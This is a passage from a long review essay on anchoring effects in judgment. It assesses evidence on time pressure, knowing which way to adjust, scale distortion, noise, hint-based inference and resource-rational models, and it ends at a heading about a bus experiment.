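None of the studies found that less time made anchoring stronger. The combined effect of time pressure was r = 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. The top of this range corresponds to only about 0.17 standard deviations.

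Study 4 is the best test of the four. Participants answered five questions that Jacowitz and Kahneman had used in 1995. The first two were for practice, and the other three asked for the height of the tallest redwood, the number of members of the United Nations, and the top speed of a house cat. Each participant saw either high or low anchors, such as 168 or 20 meters for the redwood. The researchers described each anchor as another participant's answer and showed it on the screen for 5 seconds. People in the time-pressure group then had 7 seconds to type an estimate and click a button.

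The time limit made people answer faster, in an average of 4.2 seconds instead of 9.9. The anchors had a large effect, explaining about 25 percent of the variation in answers, but this effect was not significantly larger under time pressure.

The study could still have missed a moderate increase in the anchoring effect. On its standardized scale, the anchors moved estimates by 0.67 on average. The published statistics imply that the difference in anchoring effects between the hurried and unhurried groups had a margin of error of about 0.24, more than a third of the average effect.

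The researchers also excluded 52 people who missed the 7-second deadline. Time pressure may have affected these people most, and no one in the other group had to meet that deadline. Some participants may also have started to adjust while the anchor was still on the screen.

The other three studies add less evidence than one would expect from their numbers. In Study 1, the anchors were half or twice the true length of each river, and estimates averaged 1,567 kilometers higher after the high anchors. That gap was 1,629 kilometers with the time limit and 1,507 without it, a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations. But the time limit may not have made people answer each question faster. People with the limit typically took 124 seconds to answer 12 to 17 of the 30 questions, or about 7 to 10 seconds per question. Those without it took 266 seconds for all 30, or about 9 seconds per question.

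The participants' reports fit this interpretation. Those with a time limit felt much more time pressure but reported hurrying only slightly more (3.88 against 3.82). They may have worked at their usual speed and answered fewer questions.

In Study 2, participants estimated distances by clicking on a line that ran from 0 to 1,300 kilometers. The anchor was a mark on the line, 40 percent above or below the true distance. Raising the anchor by 100 kilometers lowered estimates by about 56 kilometers, the opposite of ordinary anchoring. Participants seem to have adjusted too far away from the mark. How much time they had made no difference, but they could click only in the last 2 seconds of each question, so even those with 22 seconds may have felt rushed.

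Participants in Study 3 saw a grid of b's and d's for 2 seconds, sometimes after a hint such as "There are more than 15." They then chose between the correct number of b's and a wrong number closer to the anchor. The hint did not significantly affect their choices, with or without time pressure, although the averages differed slightly in the predicted direction. The researchers had planned to test 100 people but tested only 60.

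If an anchor does not pull estimates toward itself, an experiment cannot easily show whether time pressure strengthens the pull. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from Studies 1 and 4, especially Study 4. But Studies 2 and 3 raise another problem for the theory, because it is unclear why people would start at the anchor and stop too soon when they type a number but not when they click on a line.

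Röseler, Incerti and colleagues conclude that the current version of the model is wrong. They acknowledge that it could still hold if people complete all their steps in a tiny fraction of a second. But the theory would then lose most of its appeal, because such a fast process would hardly be deliberate and more time to think would not help.

Their results are evidence against the claim that a few extra seconds usually take people much further from a provided anchor. We can infer little from these results about self-generated anchors, which none of the four studies used, or about what people could do with several minutes and a good reason to keep thinking.

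### Could people adjust in both directions?

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues propose keeping the idea of adjustment but dropping the assumption that people only move away from the anchor. Someone might start at 1776, jump to 1795, decide that is too late and go back to 1787. If a time limit stopped them at 1795, their answer would be further from the anchor than if they had finished. If some people are moving away when time runs out and others are moving back, time pressure need not change the average.

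This would also explain why need for cognition and cognitive load had no effect in the replications. People who think harder might take more steps without ending up further from the anchor.

A model in which people can move either away from the anchor or back toward it fits almost any result. To make it testable, researchers have to say when people will do each. Simmons and colleagues had already proposed in 2010 that this depends on whether people know which side of the anchor the correct answer is on.

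They give the example of estimating how many hairs a buffalo has after considering an anchor of 500,000. Someone who has no idea might guess that the true number is a little higher and say 520,000. If this person then learns that an accurate answer will earn money, there is no obvious reason to go higher still, because the first adjustment may already have been too large or in the wrong direction. But if the anchor had been 10 hairs, the person would know that the answer was higher and could keep adjusting upward with confidence.

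This could explain why payment has so little effect on anchoring in most experiments. Payment may make people reconsider their answers, but if they do not know whether to go higher or lower, they will not consistently move away from the anchor.

### What people think of their own adjustments

Simmons and colleagues first checked whether people believe they have adjusted too little. They gave 179 students two questions with provided anchors. Half the time, the students decided whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor, as usual, and half the time the researchers told them. After each estimate, the students said whether they thought it was too high or too low.

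The researchers repeated the experiment with 198 other students, but made the direction clear by using absurd anchors. For example, everyone knows that Miami is hotter than 10°F in August. The percentages below show how many people thought they had not moved far enough:

| Question | Direction unclear | Direction clear |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from Detroit to Phoenix | 27% | 51% |
| Population of Colorado | 31% | 48% |
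| August high in Miami | 41% | 60% |
| Age of the comedian Jerry Seinfeld | 40% | 55% |

When the direction was unclear, most people thought they had moved too far from the anchor. This is a serious obstacle to deliberate correction, because someone who thinks their estimate is already too far from 1,200 miles will see no need to move it further and might move it back.

The evidence is less consistent for cases where the direction of adjustment was clear. In the first experiment, only about half of the students in these cases thought they had adjusted too little. Simmons and colleagues admit that this is not enough to explain why payment would increase adjustment, and suggest that some students took the anchors as hints that the answer was close by. In the second experiment, where the researchers said the anchors were uninformative, a majority thought they had adjusted too little.

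### Payment when people know the direction

The next experiment tested whether paying people for accuracy works when they know which way to adjust from the anchor. In it, 249 students answered ten questions with high or low anchors. Some students knew whether the correct answer was above or below each anchor. Some could also win $100 for giving the most accurate answers overall.

The chance to win reduced the anchoring index for all ten questions among students who knew the direction, but had no significant effect among those who did not. Simmons and colleagues had predicted this pattern, but the statistical support for it is weaker than the ten consistent results suggest. The difference between the two groups in the effect of payment was barely significant when the researchers measured the distance between anchors and estimates (p just under 0.05), and just short of significance when they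 used the anchoring index.

Telling people the direction reduced the average index from 0.51 to 0.32, probably in part because it stopped them from moving the wrong way. But this is not quite resistance to an anchor, because someone told that the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles has learned a fact about the river. People who want to correct their own estimates usually have no one to give them such facts.

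In another experiment, 127 students answered eight questions without any reward and could then revise their answers. More accurate revisions gave them a better chance of winning a $50 gift certificate. Half of the anchors were plausible and half were not. For example, the television show *Seinfeld* first aired in 1989, and the plausible anchor for that year was 1995, while the implausible one was 2005.

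When the anchor was implausible, students moved their answers further away from it by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, a clear effect. When it was plausible, they moved back toward it by 0.07, which was on the edge of statistical significance. Simmons and colleagues took this as evidence that motivated people adjust from provided anchors only when they know which way to adjust.

However, all of the students revised their answers with a reward in view, and they might also have moved away from 2005 if the researchers had simply asked them to reconsider. Simmons and colleagues therefore ran a version in which some people could earn $1 for each answer close to the truth and others could not. Payment again had different effects for plausible and implausible anchors (p < 0.02), but only 57 people took part. The effect for each kind of anchor reached or approached significance only in one-tailed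 tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction.

### Are self-generated anchors special?

Simmons and colleagues used the same idea to explain why payment had seemed to work only with self-generated anchors, since people usually know which way to adjust from these. When 105 people rated their certainty about the direction of adjustment for questions from Epley and Gilovich's research, the average was 5.60 out of 7 for self-generated anchors and 4.56 for provided ones. Earlier researchers might have mistaken a difference in certainty for a difference between two psychological processes.

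To separate the two, the researchers asked questions that would lead people to the same self-generated anchor but leave some of them unsure which way to adjust. Some people estimated the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human, and others estimated the average body temperature of a bobcat. Both groups could start from normal human body temperature, about 98.6°F. The first group knew the answer had to be higher, but hardly anyone knows whether bobcats are warmer or cooler than people.

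As before, participants could then revise their answers and win a prize for accuracy. Those estimating the human record moved an average of 0.24 standard deviations further from 98.6, and those estimating the bobcat's temperature moved 0.21 standard deviations back toward it. Both changes were statistically significant.

The anchor was the same in both groups, so a difference between self-generated and provided anchors cannot explain the result. But the questions differed in other ways. The highest temperature on record is by definition extreme, which may have encouraged people to raise their answers on a second look. The study again did not include a group that revised its answers without a reward. The final analysis included only 225 of the 331 participants, mainly because the researchers left out people who did not know normal body temperature or said they had not used it.

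Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of these experiments. The closest later test is the metastudy, in which payment and information about the direction each had little or no effect on anchoring. The payment result is compatible with the theory, which predicts that payment won't help people who are unsure of the direction. The direction result is harder to reconcile with the large drop in the index, from 0.51 to 0.32, that Simmons and colleagues reported.

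By contrast, Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, found smaller effects or none in studies where the anchor gave information about the direction. As with payment, the meta-analysis is the better guide. But neither result shows whether payment works better when people know the direction, because that requires comparing the effect of payment with and without that knowledge.

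The theory has mixed support from other work. It fits the Nairobi experiment, where a very large bonus failed to reduce anchoring on arbitrary numbers that didn't show students which way to adjust. It does not explain why warnings failed with self-generated anchors, or why extra time had no effect on the river estimates even though participants learned whether each river was longer or shorter than the anchor. But the river study was a weak test of extra time and offered no reward for using it well.

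### Reasons to stop other than lack of effort

People may also stop close to an anchor because a large adjustment seems extreme. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested this in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, which reports seven studies with 5,279 participants. They varied how far people could move from the anchor, a limit that obviously gave no information about the correct answer. In six of the studies, a low limit made people more reluctant to go past a given distance from the anchor than a high limit did.

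For example, a move of 6 units might seem bold if the maximum is 7 but moderate if it is 15, even though reaching 6 takes the same effort in both cases. Under this explanation, people still fail to move far enough, but not necessarily because they are too lazy or too hurried to continue. A person who wants to avoid an extreme answer may still want to avoid it after another minute of thought.

Janiszewski and Uy proposed in 2008 that people adjust less from precise numbers than from round ones because a precise anchor makes them think in finer units. The same number of steps would then take them a shorter distance. For example, a shopper who thinks $5,000 is too high might consider $4,500 next, while one who starts from $4,988 might go down only to $4,950.

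FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment* records one successful replication, by Chandler. People with more motivation to adjust also moved further from the anchor, and this effect was very large, according to the figures in Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018). But the replication did not confirm the original finding that the effect of precision depended on motivation. The larger metastudy found that precision had a small or null effect on anchoring, so smaller adjustment steps probably explain little of anchoring in general.

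## What else could the anchor change besides memory and adjustment?

Psychologists have proposed other accounts of anchoring, which differ on where a deliberate correction would have to act. An anchor might change what numbers mean to people, or it might work mainly because people are unsure of the answer. It might also bias the careful thinking people hope will protect them.

### Scale distortion

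Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring* (2012) that an anchor changes how people use the number scale but not what they believe about the object. A number can seem large or small depending on which numbers came before it. For example, after someone has thought about 5 pounds, 1,000 pounds seems heavier than usual.

Suppose a man is picturing a giraffe and would normally estimate its weight at 1,100 pounds. If he has just considered a weight of 5 pounds, 1,100 seems too heavy for the giraffe, and 900 seems about right. He answers 900, even though his mental picture of the giraffe hasn't changed.

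Frederick and Mochon's best evidence comes from experiments in which people judged one object after another without comparing them. In one that Harris and Speekenbrink describe, people who first estimated a blue whale's weight in pounds gave higher estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds than people who had made no earlier estimate. Estimating the whale's weight in tons did not have this effect. Both groups had thought about the same animal, so if those thoughts had caused the effect, the unit should not have mattered.

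Mochon and Frederick (2013) found a similar pattern with prices. People said whether a camera costs more or less than $6, $900, a pack of AA batteries (about $6) or a washing machine (about $900), and then estimated its price. Estimates averaged $164 after the $6 anchor and $376 after the $900 anchor, an anchoring index of about 0.24. But they averaged $158 after the batteries and $189 after the washing machine, which did not differ significantly. In related experiments, an anchor affected estimates of a camera's price about as much when people had compared the anchor with the price of a GPS device instead of the camera's. So the number seemed to matter more than the object people compared it with.

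If this is right, reviewing what one knows about giraffes cannot correct the estimate, because those beliefs were never biased. Listing reasons why the anchor is wrong should not help much either. But anchoring would often do less harm. Someone choosing a trailer to move the giraffe might pick the same one with or without the anchor, if they relied on their impression of the animal rather than the figure they gave. The distortion would still matter when the number itself is the decision, such as a bid or a prison sentence.

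### Anchors in different units

An anchor in tons should not distort the scale of pounds. Harris and Speekenbrink suspected that Frederick and Mochon had found no effect across units because they had not asked people to compare the two animals. They asked American adults online to estimate a giraffe's weight in pounds, in most cases after estimating an elephant's. Some participants also said whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant before they gave the giraffe's weight. The analysis included 835 people:

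| Unit for the elephant | Compared the two animals? | Average estimate for the giraffe (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| No elephant question | No | 1,131 |
| Pounds | No | 1,488 |
| Tons | No | 1,065 |
| Pounds | Yes | 1,593 |
| Tons | Yes | 1,588 |

Without the comparison, the results matched Frederick and Mochon's. With the comparison, the elephant raised estimates of the giraffe's weight by about the same amount whether people guessed the elephant's weight in pounds or in tons. The typical guess in tons was 3, so a small number led to higher estimates, the opposite of what number priming predicts. The result for tons with a comparison is statistically significant only if the analysis leaves out five people who put the giraffe at less than 10 pounds, probably because they answered in tons by mistake.

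A defender of scale distortion can reply that the comparison led people to convert 3 tons into 6,000 pounds, and that this larger number then distorted the scale. Harris and Speekenbrink accept that this could explain their first experiment. It would also explain why tons had no effect without a comparison, since people then had no reason to convert. However, people can know that an elephant is heavier than a giraffe without converting any units.

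Their next two experiments made conversion much harder by asking for the giraffe's height in feet. In one, people who had first estimated a wolf's weight in pounds and said whether a giraffe weighs more guessed 16.5 feet on average, while people who had answered no earlier questions guessed 19.8. In the other, people first compared the giraffe's weight with a number from four spinning wheels, which stopped at either a little over 100 pounds or a little over 4,000. Height estimates averaged 15.3 feet after the low number, 15.7 after the high one and 17.1 with no anchor.

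These results are less convincing because the two groups gave almost the same estimates, even though their anchors differed by a factor of about 40. If the high anchor had any effect, it seems to have lowered estimates. Harris and Speekenbrink suggest that 4,000 pounds may have been too extreme. A simpler possibility is that any question about a giraffe's weight lowers people's estimates of its height. This would also explain the experiment with the wolf, which had no high anchor.

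In their last experiment, 598 people read an imaginary credit card bill for $1,937.28 and decided how much to repay. The bill gave the minimum payment as $38.74 or as 2 percent of the balance, or did not mention one. Among those who did not pay in full, the average repayment was $221 with the minimum in dollars, $232 with the percentage and $340 with no minimum. The medians were $94, $150 and $200, a larger difference between the two units. Stating the minimum as a percentage therefore weakened the effect but did not remove it.

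This experiment resembles a real decision, but it is a poor test of scale distortion. People can easily work out that 2 percent of about $1,900 is a little under $40, so they may have converted the percentage into dollars. A minimum payment is also relevant to the decision, and some people may have taken it as a suggestion of what was normal to pay.

These experiments show that an anchor can have an effect across units, but they don't rule out scale distortion. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that anchors from a different dimension had smaller effects or none, roughly as the theory would predict.

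### Other numbers between the anchor and the estimate

*Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) presents a stronger challenge. If an anchor distorts the scale, the effect should last only until people consider another number on that scale. Bahník asked 512 people in Prague about 13 sizes in meters, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. For each one, a device like a slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether the true size was larger or smaller. After all 13 comparisons, they estimated the sizes in the same order, so 12 other questions about meters separated each anchor from its estimate.

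The anchors still affected estimates for every object. Moving an anchor from 1 to 1,000 meters raised the estimate by 234 meters on average (95 percent confidence interval 173 to 294), an anchoring index of about 0.23.

According to scale distortion theory, the previous estimate should have mattered most, because it was the last number people had considered in meters. But when an estimate was 1,000 meters higher, the next was only about 35 meters higher. Even that difference may only reflect a habit of giving similar answers in a row.

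One possible reply is that participants settled on an estimate during the comparison, while the anchor was still distorting the scale, and remembered it later. But this doesn't easily explain why Mochon and Frederick found that people can compare the anchor with a GPS device and still show the effect when they price a camera, since they had no reason to settle on a camera's price during the comparison. Participants may instead have remembered the anchors and thought of them again when they made their estimates. Or they may have treated meters of tower and meters of waterfall as separate scales. This last reply would preserve the theory but make it much narrower, and it would leave unexplained why the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, both very tall structures, don't share a scale.

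Bahník's participants considered many other numbers in meters, and a large anchoring effect remained. This gives some reason to doubt a remedy that the theory seems to offer. If other numbers can reset the scale, people could protect themselves by thinking of a few before they answer, even if they didn't know how far the anchor had moved them.

Scale distortion may still explain why judging one object affects the next judgment when people make no comparison, as with the whale and the giraffe. Bahník points out that other theories do not easily predict this effect. Scale distortion is a less promising explanation of anchoring in the two-question procedure, where Bahník and Strack's temperature experiments also found that what people compare with the anchor matters.

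### The noise account

Harris and Speekenbrink tentatively suggest why the washing machine did not work as an anchor. People may be less sure what a washing machine costs than what a camera costs. If so, comparing the two might change their estimate of the washing machine's price more than their estimate of the camera's. An explicit anchor of $900 cannot change in this way. On this view, the more uncertain a value is, the more it moves.

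*Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2022) distinguishes anchoring bias, the anchor's pull on judgment, from noise, the random variation in people's judgments. The anchoring effect that experimenters measure depends on both. A person who is unsure of an answer finds a wide range of values plausible, so the anchor can move the estimate further.

How far an anchor moves an estimate depends on both the anchor's pull and the person's uncertainty. Suppose an anchor moves people 30 percent of the way from the middle of their plausible range to the end nearer the anchor. A woman who believes the Mississippi is between 2,200 and 2,500 miles long would move her estimate by 45 miles. A man who finds anything from 1,500 to 3,200 miles plausible would move his by 255 miles, although the anchor has the same pull on both of them. If the pull were zero, neither estimate would move, however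 unsure they were.

Lee and Morewedge tested this by varying the size of the quantities people judged. People's guesses about large quantities vary more than guesses about small ones. For example, if guesses about 20 dots typically miss by 4, guesses about 200 dots might miss by 40. In 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, anchoring effects grew with the size of the quantity, both when people stated the most they would pay for donuts and hotels and when they estimated the number of dots in a picture.

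The dots matter because expensive goods differ from cheap ones in many other ways. People buy hotel rooms less often than donuts, for example, and may expect to bargain over them. Pictures with different numbers of dots avoid most of these problems. *Perceptual anchoring effects* adds a little support, since its anchors had the most influence when the stimulus was most ambiguous. But this result concerns the comparison with the anchor, not the estimate that followed.

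The noise account's main difficulty is that it explains the size of the anchoring effect better than its cause. Lee and Morewedge compared relevant anchors with irrelevant ones and found that noise alone did not produce an anchoring effect. Something else must pull estimates toward the anchor, and the noise account is compatible with several theories of what that is.

This suggests that knowing more about the subject should reduce anchoring more than vigilance does. A warning reminds people to be careful but does not narrow the range of answers they find plausible. The students whom Wilson and colleagues warned about anchoring still knew almost nothing about the number of physicians in town. A large reward would also not help people who cannot learn more before they answer. But learning the length of a similar river would narrow the range and so reduce the effect, even for someone who had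 never heard of anchoring.

People may also find it easier to detect their own uncertainty than an anchor's influence. Someone who cannot tell whether an anchor of 1,200 miles affected their estimate may still know that they would have accepted anything between 1,000 and 3,000. Knowing this would give them a reason to look for more information, but they still would not know how far to correct.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that people who thought they knew more about the subject showed smaller anchoring effects, as the noise account predicts. The account can also explain why incentives made little or no difference and, if distracted people judge less precisely, why cognitive load made the effect larger.

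However, these results do little to distinguish the noise account from insufficient adjustment, which also predicts less anchoring among people who know more. The finding about knowledge is also only a correlation, since the researchers did not assign people to know more or less, and it concerns how much people believed they knew. Someone who is confidently wrong also has a narrow plausible range, so a small anchoring effect does not mean an estimate is accurate.

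### When careful thought produces anchoring

Kevin Blankenship, Duane Wegener and colleagues argued in *Elaboration and Consequences of Anchored Estimates* (2008) that deliberate thought can produce anchoring, whereas most accounts consider only whether it reduces the effect. They drew on research into how people form and change attitudes, a field in which Wegener and Richard Petty had developed the flexible correction model.

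In that research, the same influence can work with or without much thought. For example, a speaker's expertise may be reason enough for inattentive listeners to agree, while it may persuade attentive listeners by making ambiguous arguments seem stronger. The attitude-based account treats anchors the same way. According to *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, people who think little may take the anchor as a hint about the true value. When people think harder, they look for relevant evidence, and the anchor biases what they find, as in selective accessibility, and can also bias how they interpret it.

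Suppose a woman considers whether the Mississippi is 3,000 miles long and remembers that a barge takes weeks to travel down it. The trip might take weeks on a river half that length. But with 3,000 miles in mind, she takes the long trip as a sign that the river is extremely long, and estimates 2,700. A man who gives the question no thought also answers 2,700, because he assumes the anchor is roughly right.

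If both later learn that a computer picked the anchor at random, the man has no reason left to believe his answer. But the woman still remembers the fact about the barges, which is true and doesn't remind her of the anchor, so she may keep her estimate. The account therefore predicts that anchored answers last longer and resist change more when people reached them by careful thought.

Deliberation would then contribute to the problem, because it gives people reasons that remain after the anchor is gone. Checking her answer would not help the woman much if she went over the same reasons and interpreted them in the same way. It might even make her more confident.

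This also makes it hard to attribute anchoring to System 1 alone. In *Correction, uncertainty, and anchoring effects*, Lee and Morewedge (2023) make the related argument that evidence for deliberate adjustment supports the psychologist De Neys's proposal that System 1 and System 2 are not mutually exclusive.

Bahník cites an experiment by Yoon and Fong (2019) in which random anchors still influenced what people would pay for goods eight weeks later, although the effect had become smaller. This does not show that careful thought made the effect last. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, published in a journal for undergraduate research, tested this more directly and found that neither how deeply people thought nor a delay affected anchoring.

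The metastudy's pattern also fits the attitude-based account less well than it fits insufficient adjustment or noise. The effect was larger under cognitive load, but distraction should weaken an effect that comes from careful thought, which was also a problem for selective accessibility. Defenders can reply that distracted people use the anchor as a hint instead, so the effect need not shrink. But if anchoring can happen with either a lot of thought or a little, the account makes no clear prediction about the size of the effect, which is what most experiments measure.

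The Nairobi bonus experiment and the replications by Röseler, Bögler and colleagues also suggest that extra thought neither strengthens nor weakens anchoring much. None of this settles the more distinctive claim that careful thought makes anchored answers harder to change. An experiment to test that claim would need to vary how hard people think about a question and later give them good reason to abandon their answers.

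## When is it reasonable to give weight to an anchor?

Some of an anchor's influence may be sensible inference, although the explanations so far describe it as an error that people would remove if they could. Someone who doesn't know how long the Mississippi is, and is asked a question that mentions 3,500 miles, may reasonably suspect that the number is related to the answer.

### Anchors as hints

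The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people understand each other partly by assuming that speakers cooperate, which includes saying relevant things. If a colleague asks whether an apartment costs more or less than $400,000, the listener will probably assume that it costs about that much, because otherwise the question would be odd. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz applied this idea to experiments. Participants may take the experimenter's number as a hint, as they would in ordinary conversation, although the experimenter chose it for a different reason.

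*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes an experiment by Zhang and Schwarz that fits this account. People estimated the price of a product after seeing either a precise anchor, such as $29.75, or a round one, such as $30. The precise anchor had more influence, but only if it was relevant, such as a major retailer's current price. When a computer had generated the number, precision made no difference. This is sensible, because a precise figure suggests knowledge only if it comes from someone who might know the price.

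### How much weight a hint deserves

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new information should change a belief. Suppose a woman's best guess for the length of the Mississippi is 2,000 miles, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 600. She hears the anchor of 3,500 and takes it as a rough report of the true length, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1,200. The anchor then deserves this weight:

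w = σ² ÷ (σ² + s²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of her belief and s is the standard deviation of the hint's errors. The hint's weight is 360,000 ÷ (360,000 + 1,440,000), or 0.2, so her new estimate should be 0.2 × 3,500 + 0.8 × 2,000, or 2,300 miles.

The weight changes with what she knows and how far she trusts the number:

| Her uncertainty (σ) | Error in the hint (s) | Weight of the anchor | Estimate (miles) |
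|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,200 | 0.06 | 2,088 |
| 600 | 1,200 | 0.20 | 2,300 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 0.50 | 2,750 |
| 600 | No limit (a random number) | 0 | 2,000 |

Someone estimating a river's length has no reason to give weight to a number she knows is random, because that number would have been just as likely to come up if the river were half as long.

The same kind of weighted average could also describe a biased estimate, so we can't tell from her answer alone whether she reasoned well. The formula also implies that people who know less should give the anchor more weight. Researchers find less anchoring among people who think they know more, but the noise account and insufficient adjustment predict that too.

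Under the formula, if everyone gives the anchor the same weight, the anchoring index equals that weight. An index of 0.55, which Kahneman calls typical, would therefore be reasonable only for people who trust the anchor slightly more than their own knowledge. That might be true of a museum visitor who has never thought about the height of redwoods, but it is less plausible for people who know a fair amount about what they are estimating.

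### When the number is plainly random

If anchoring were entirely a response to hints, it should disappear when people know that the number is random. Random anchors do have smaller effects in the studies pooled in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, and so do less informative anchors in the experiment reported in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*. Exploratory analyses of that experiment suggested that informativeness and extremity mattered more than the other factors tested. According to *50 Years of Anchoring*, both projects also found smaller effects when the anchor and the estimate were on different dimensions.

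The result for different dimensions supports the hint account only modestly. A weight in pounds is a poor hint about a length in feet, but selective accessibility and scale distortion also predict that it will be a weak anchor. The result for informativeness is stronger evidence because it concerns what people believe about the number. Yoon and colleagues mention a similar finding by Frederick, Mochon and Danilowitz, who used general-knowledge questions. Anchors that participants took from the serial numbers on receipts in their wallets had less effect than anchors that were part of the question.

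But a weaker effect can still be large. The anchoring index was about 0.49 for the phone and birth-year digits in the Nairobi bonus experiment, and about 0.23 for the slot-machine numbers in Bahník's experiment. Cheek and colleagues found an effect even with an anchor as absurd as −31 stairs. It is hard to see what anyone could reasonably have inferred from these numbers. For factual questions, then, sensible inference can explain only part of the anchoring effect.

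### Random numbers and prices

Anchoring matters to economists mainly because it might affect what people will pay. Standard economic theory assumes that people know roughly what things are worth to them. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec challenged this assumption in an experiment with 55 students in an MBA class. They asked the students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of six products, including a cordless keyboard, a bottle of wine and a box of Belgian chocolates. Then they stated the most they would pay for each.

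The students had a good reason to answer honestly. The experimenters used a procedure in which a random draw sets the price, and a person buys the product at that price if it is below the maximum they stated. Someone who understates their maximum may miss a good deal, and someone who overstates it may pay more than the product is worth to them.

The fifth of the class with the highest digits offered between 2.2 and 3.0 times as much as the fifth with the lowest, depending on the product. Yet the students ranked the products sensibly. Ariely and his coauthors called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", in which an arbitrary number sets the general level of people's valuations and the valuations are then consistent with each other.

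Later experiments mostly found smaller effects than the original. A Swedish team led by Bergman found significant but smaller effects for five of six products. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the experiment in a laboratory in 2012, using random numbers from a computer. Collins (2016), in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes their conclusion that the effects were "very weak" for ordinary goods and absent for lotteries. Fudenberg and his coauthors still thought the effect was real, because people with the highest anchors consistently asked higher prices for goods they were selling than people with the lowest did.

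The meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, *Anchoring in economics*, puts these results in context. Across its 53 studies, the average correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.27, and studies published later tended to find smaller effects. The correlation also depended on the kind of anchor:

| Anchor | Studies | Average correlation | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
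| Explicitly random | 23 | 0.205 | 0.136 to 0.272 |
| Fixed number with no explanation | 20 | 0.275 | 0.101 to 0.433 |
| Relevant to the item | 10 | 0.415 | 0.328 to 0.495 |

A correlation of 0.205 means that random anchors account for about 4 percent of the variation in prices, compared with about 17 percent for relevant anchors. The hint account predicts this ordering. However, random anchors still had a clear effect on average, which they would not have had if people gave them no weight.

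### Did people know the numbers were meaningless?

Participants can think a random anchor is informative. The explicitly random anchors in the meta-analysis include social security digits, which Chapman and Johnson used in 1999 in experiments that asked people to set a selling price for a lottery. According to Yoon and colleagues, 34 percent of participants in one of these experiments and 15 percent in another said they had considered the digits informative. Those participants showed stronger anchoring in only one of the two experiments.

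An experiment at the University of Amsterdam left participants with almost no doubt about where the number came from. Each of the 316 participants, mostly economics students, rolled a ten-sided die twice in front of an experimenter to set a price, so a 6 and then a 4 meant €6.40. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then gave the lowest price they would accept. The wine had cost the experimenters €6.00 or €7.50 a bottle.

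The half with higher rolls asked for €6.07 on average and the half with lower rolls asked for €5.79, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two halves' anchors were about €5 apart, so the anchoring index was roughly 0.06, and the margin of error rules out an index much above 0.2. The anchors covered most of the range of prices that people were likely to ask, so the result is unlikely to be due to anchors too extreme to have an effect.

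The same researchers then reviewed other experiments in which people's valuations had real consequences. Only Fudenberg and his coauthors had also used numbers whose random origin was completely clear to participants. The effect in the two sets of experiments combined was very close to zero, while studies with informative or ambiguous anchors found a sizable one. On this view, people err in taking a meaningless number for a meaningful one, but otherwise use it sensibly.

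Two other studies weaken this conclusion. Yoon and colleagues compared social security digits with random numbers, and classroom sessions with laboratory ones, to find out why earlier results had differed. Neither difference explained the conflicting results, and anchoring appeared throughout. It also appeared when they gave each product a different anchor, and when they asked people to think about similar products they had bought. A possible reply is that their instructions did not say how the random number was produced, so some participants may have thought it was related to the price.

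Ioannidis (2023), in *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness*, tested that reply more directly in an online experiment that varied how much people learned about the process that had produced the anchor. People who received more information showed stronger anchoring, although he had expected the information to weaken it by making the number harder to see as meaningful. The simple hint account does not predict this result. One guess is that the longer explanation drew more attention to the number.

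A plainly meaningless anchor therefore seems to have at most a small effect on how people price an ordinary product, though the cleanest evidence comes from only two research teams. The effect on answers to factual questions is much larger. One plausible reason is that someone selling a bottle of wine can judge its value by how much they like wine, while the students in Nairobi knew almost nothing that could help them estimate how long light takes to reach Jupiter.

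### Stopping early to save time

Another defense of anchoring accepts that the estimate is biased but holds that removing the bias would cost more than it is worth. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and their coauthors developed a model of this kind, which they call resource-rational because it makes the best use of limited time and mental effort. People start at the anchor and adjust, as in the insufficient adjustment theory, but they choose the number of adjustments to balance two costs:

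t* = the value of t that minimizes E[cost(x, x̂ₜ)] + γt

Here x is the true value, x̂ₜ is the estimate after t adjustments, E is the expected value, and γ is the penalty for the time one adjustment takes. In the model, each adjustment removes a roughly constant proportion of the remaining bias, so each one reduces the bias by less than the one before, while the time penalty stays the same.

Suppose the anchor is 1,000 miles from the best answer a person could reach, and each adjustment removes 30 percent of the remaining error. Suppose also that the time for one adjustment is worth as much to the person as 60 miles of accuracy:

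| Adjustments | Remaining error | Cost of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 490 | 120 | 610 |
| 4 | 240 | 240 | 480 |
| 5 | 168 | 300 | 468 |
| 6 | 118 | 360 | 478 |
| 8 | 58 | 480 | 538 |

The best policy is to stop after five adjustments, which leaves an error of 168 miles. If errors mattered twice as much, the person should make seven adjustments, which would leave 82 miles. If time were twice as valuable instead, the person should stop after three, which would leave 343 miles.

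In the simple loop, people move in one direction until they reach a plausible value, but in this model each step is a small random change up or down. The person always accepts a change that makes the estimate more plausible, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less plausible. This suggests why payment might not help when the anchor is already plausible. Values on either side of it seem about equally likely, so extra steps tend to cancel out.

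### An experiment with buses

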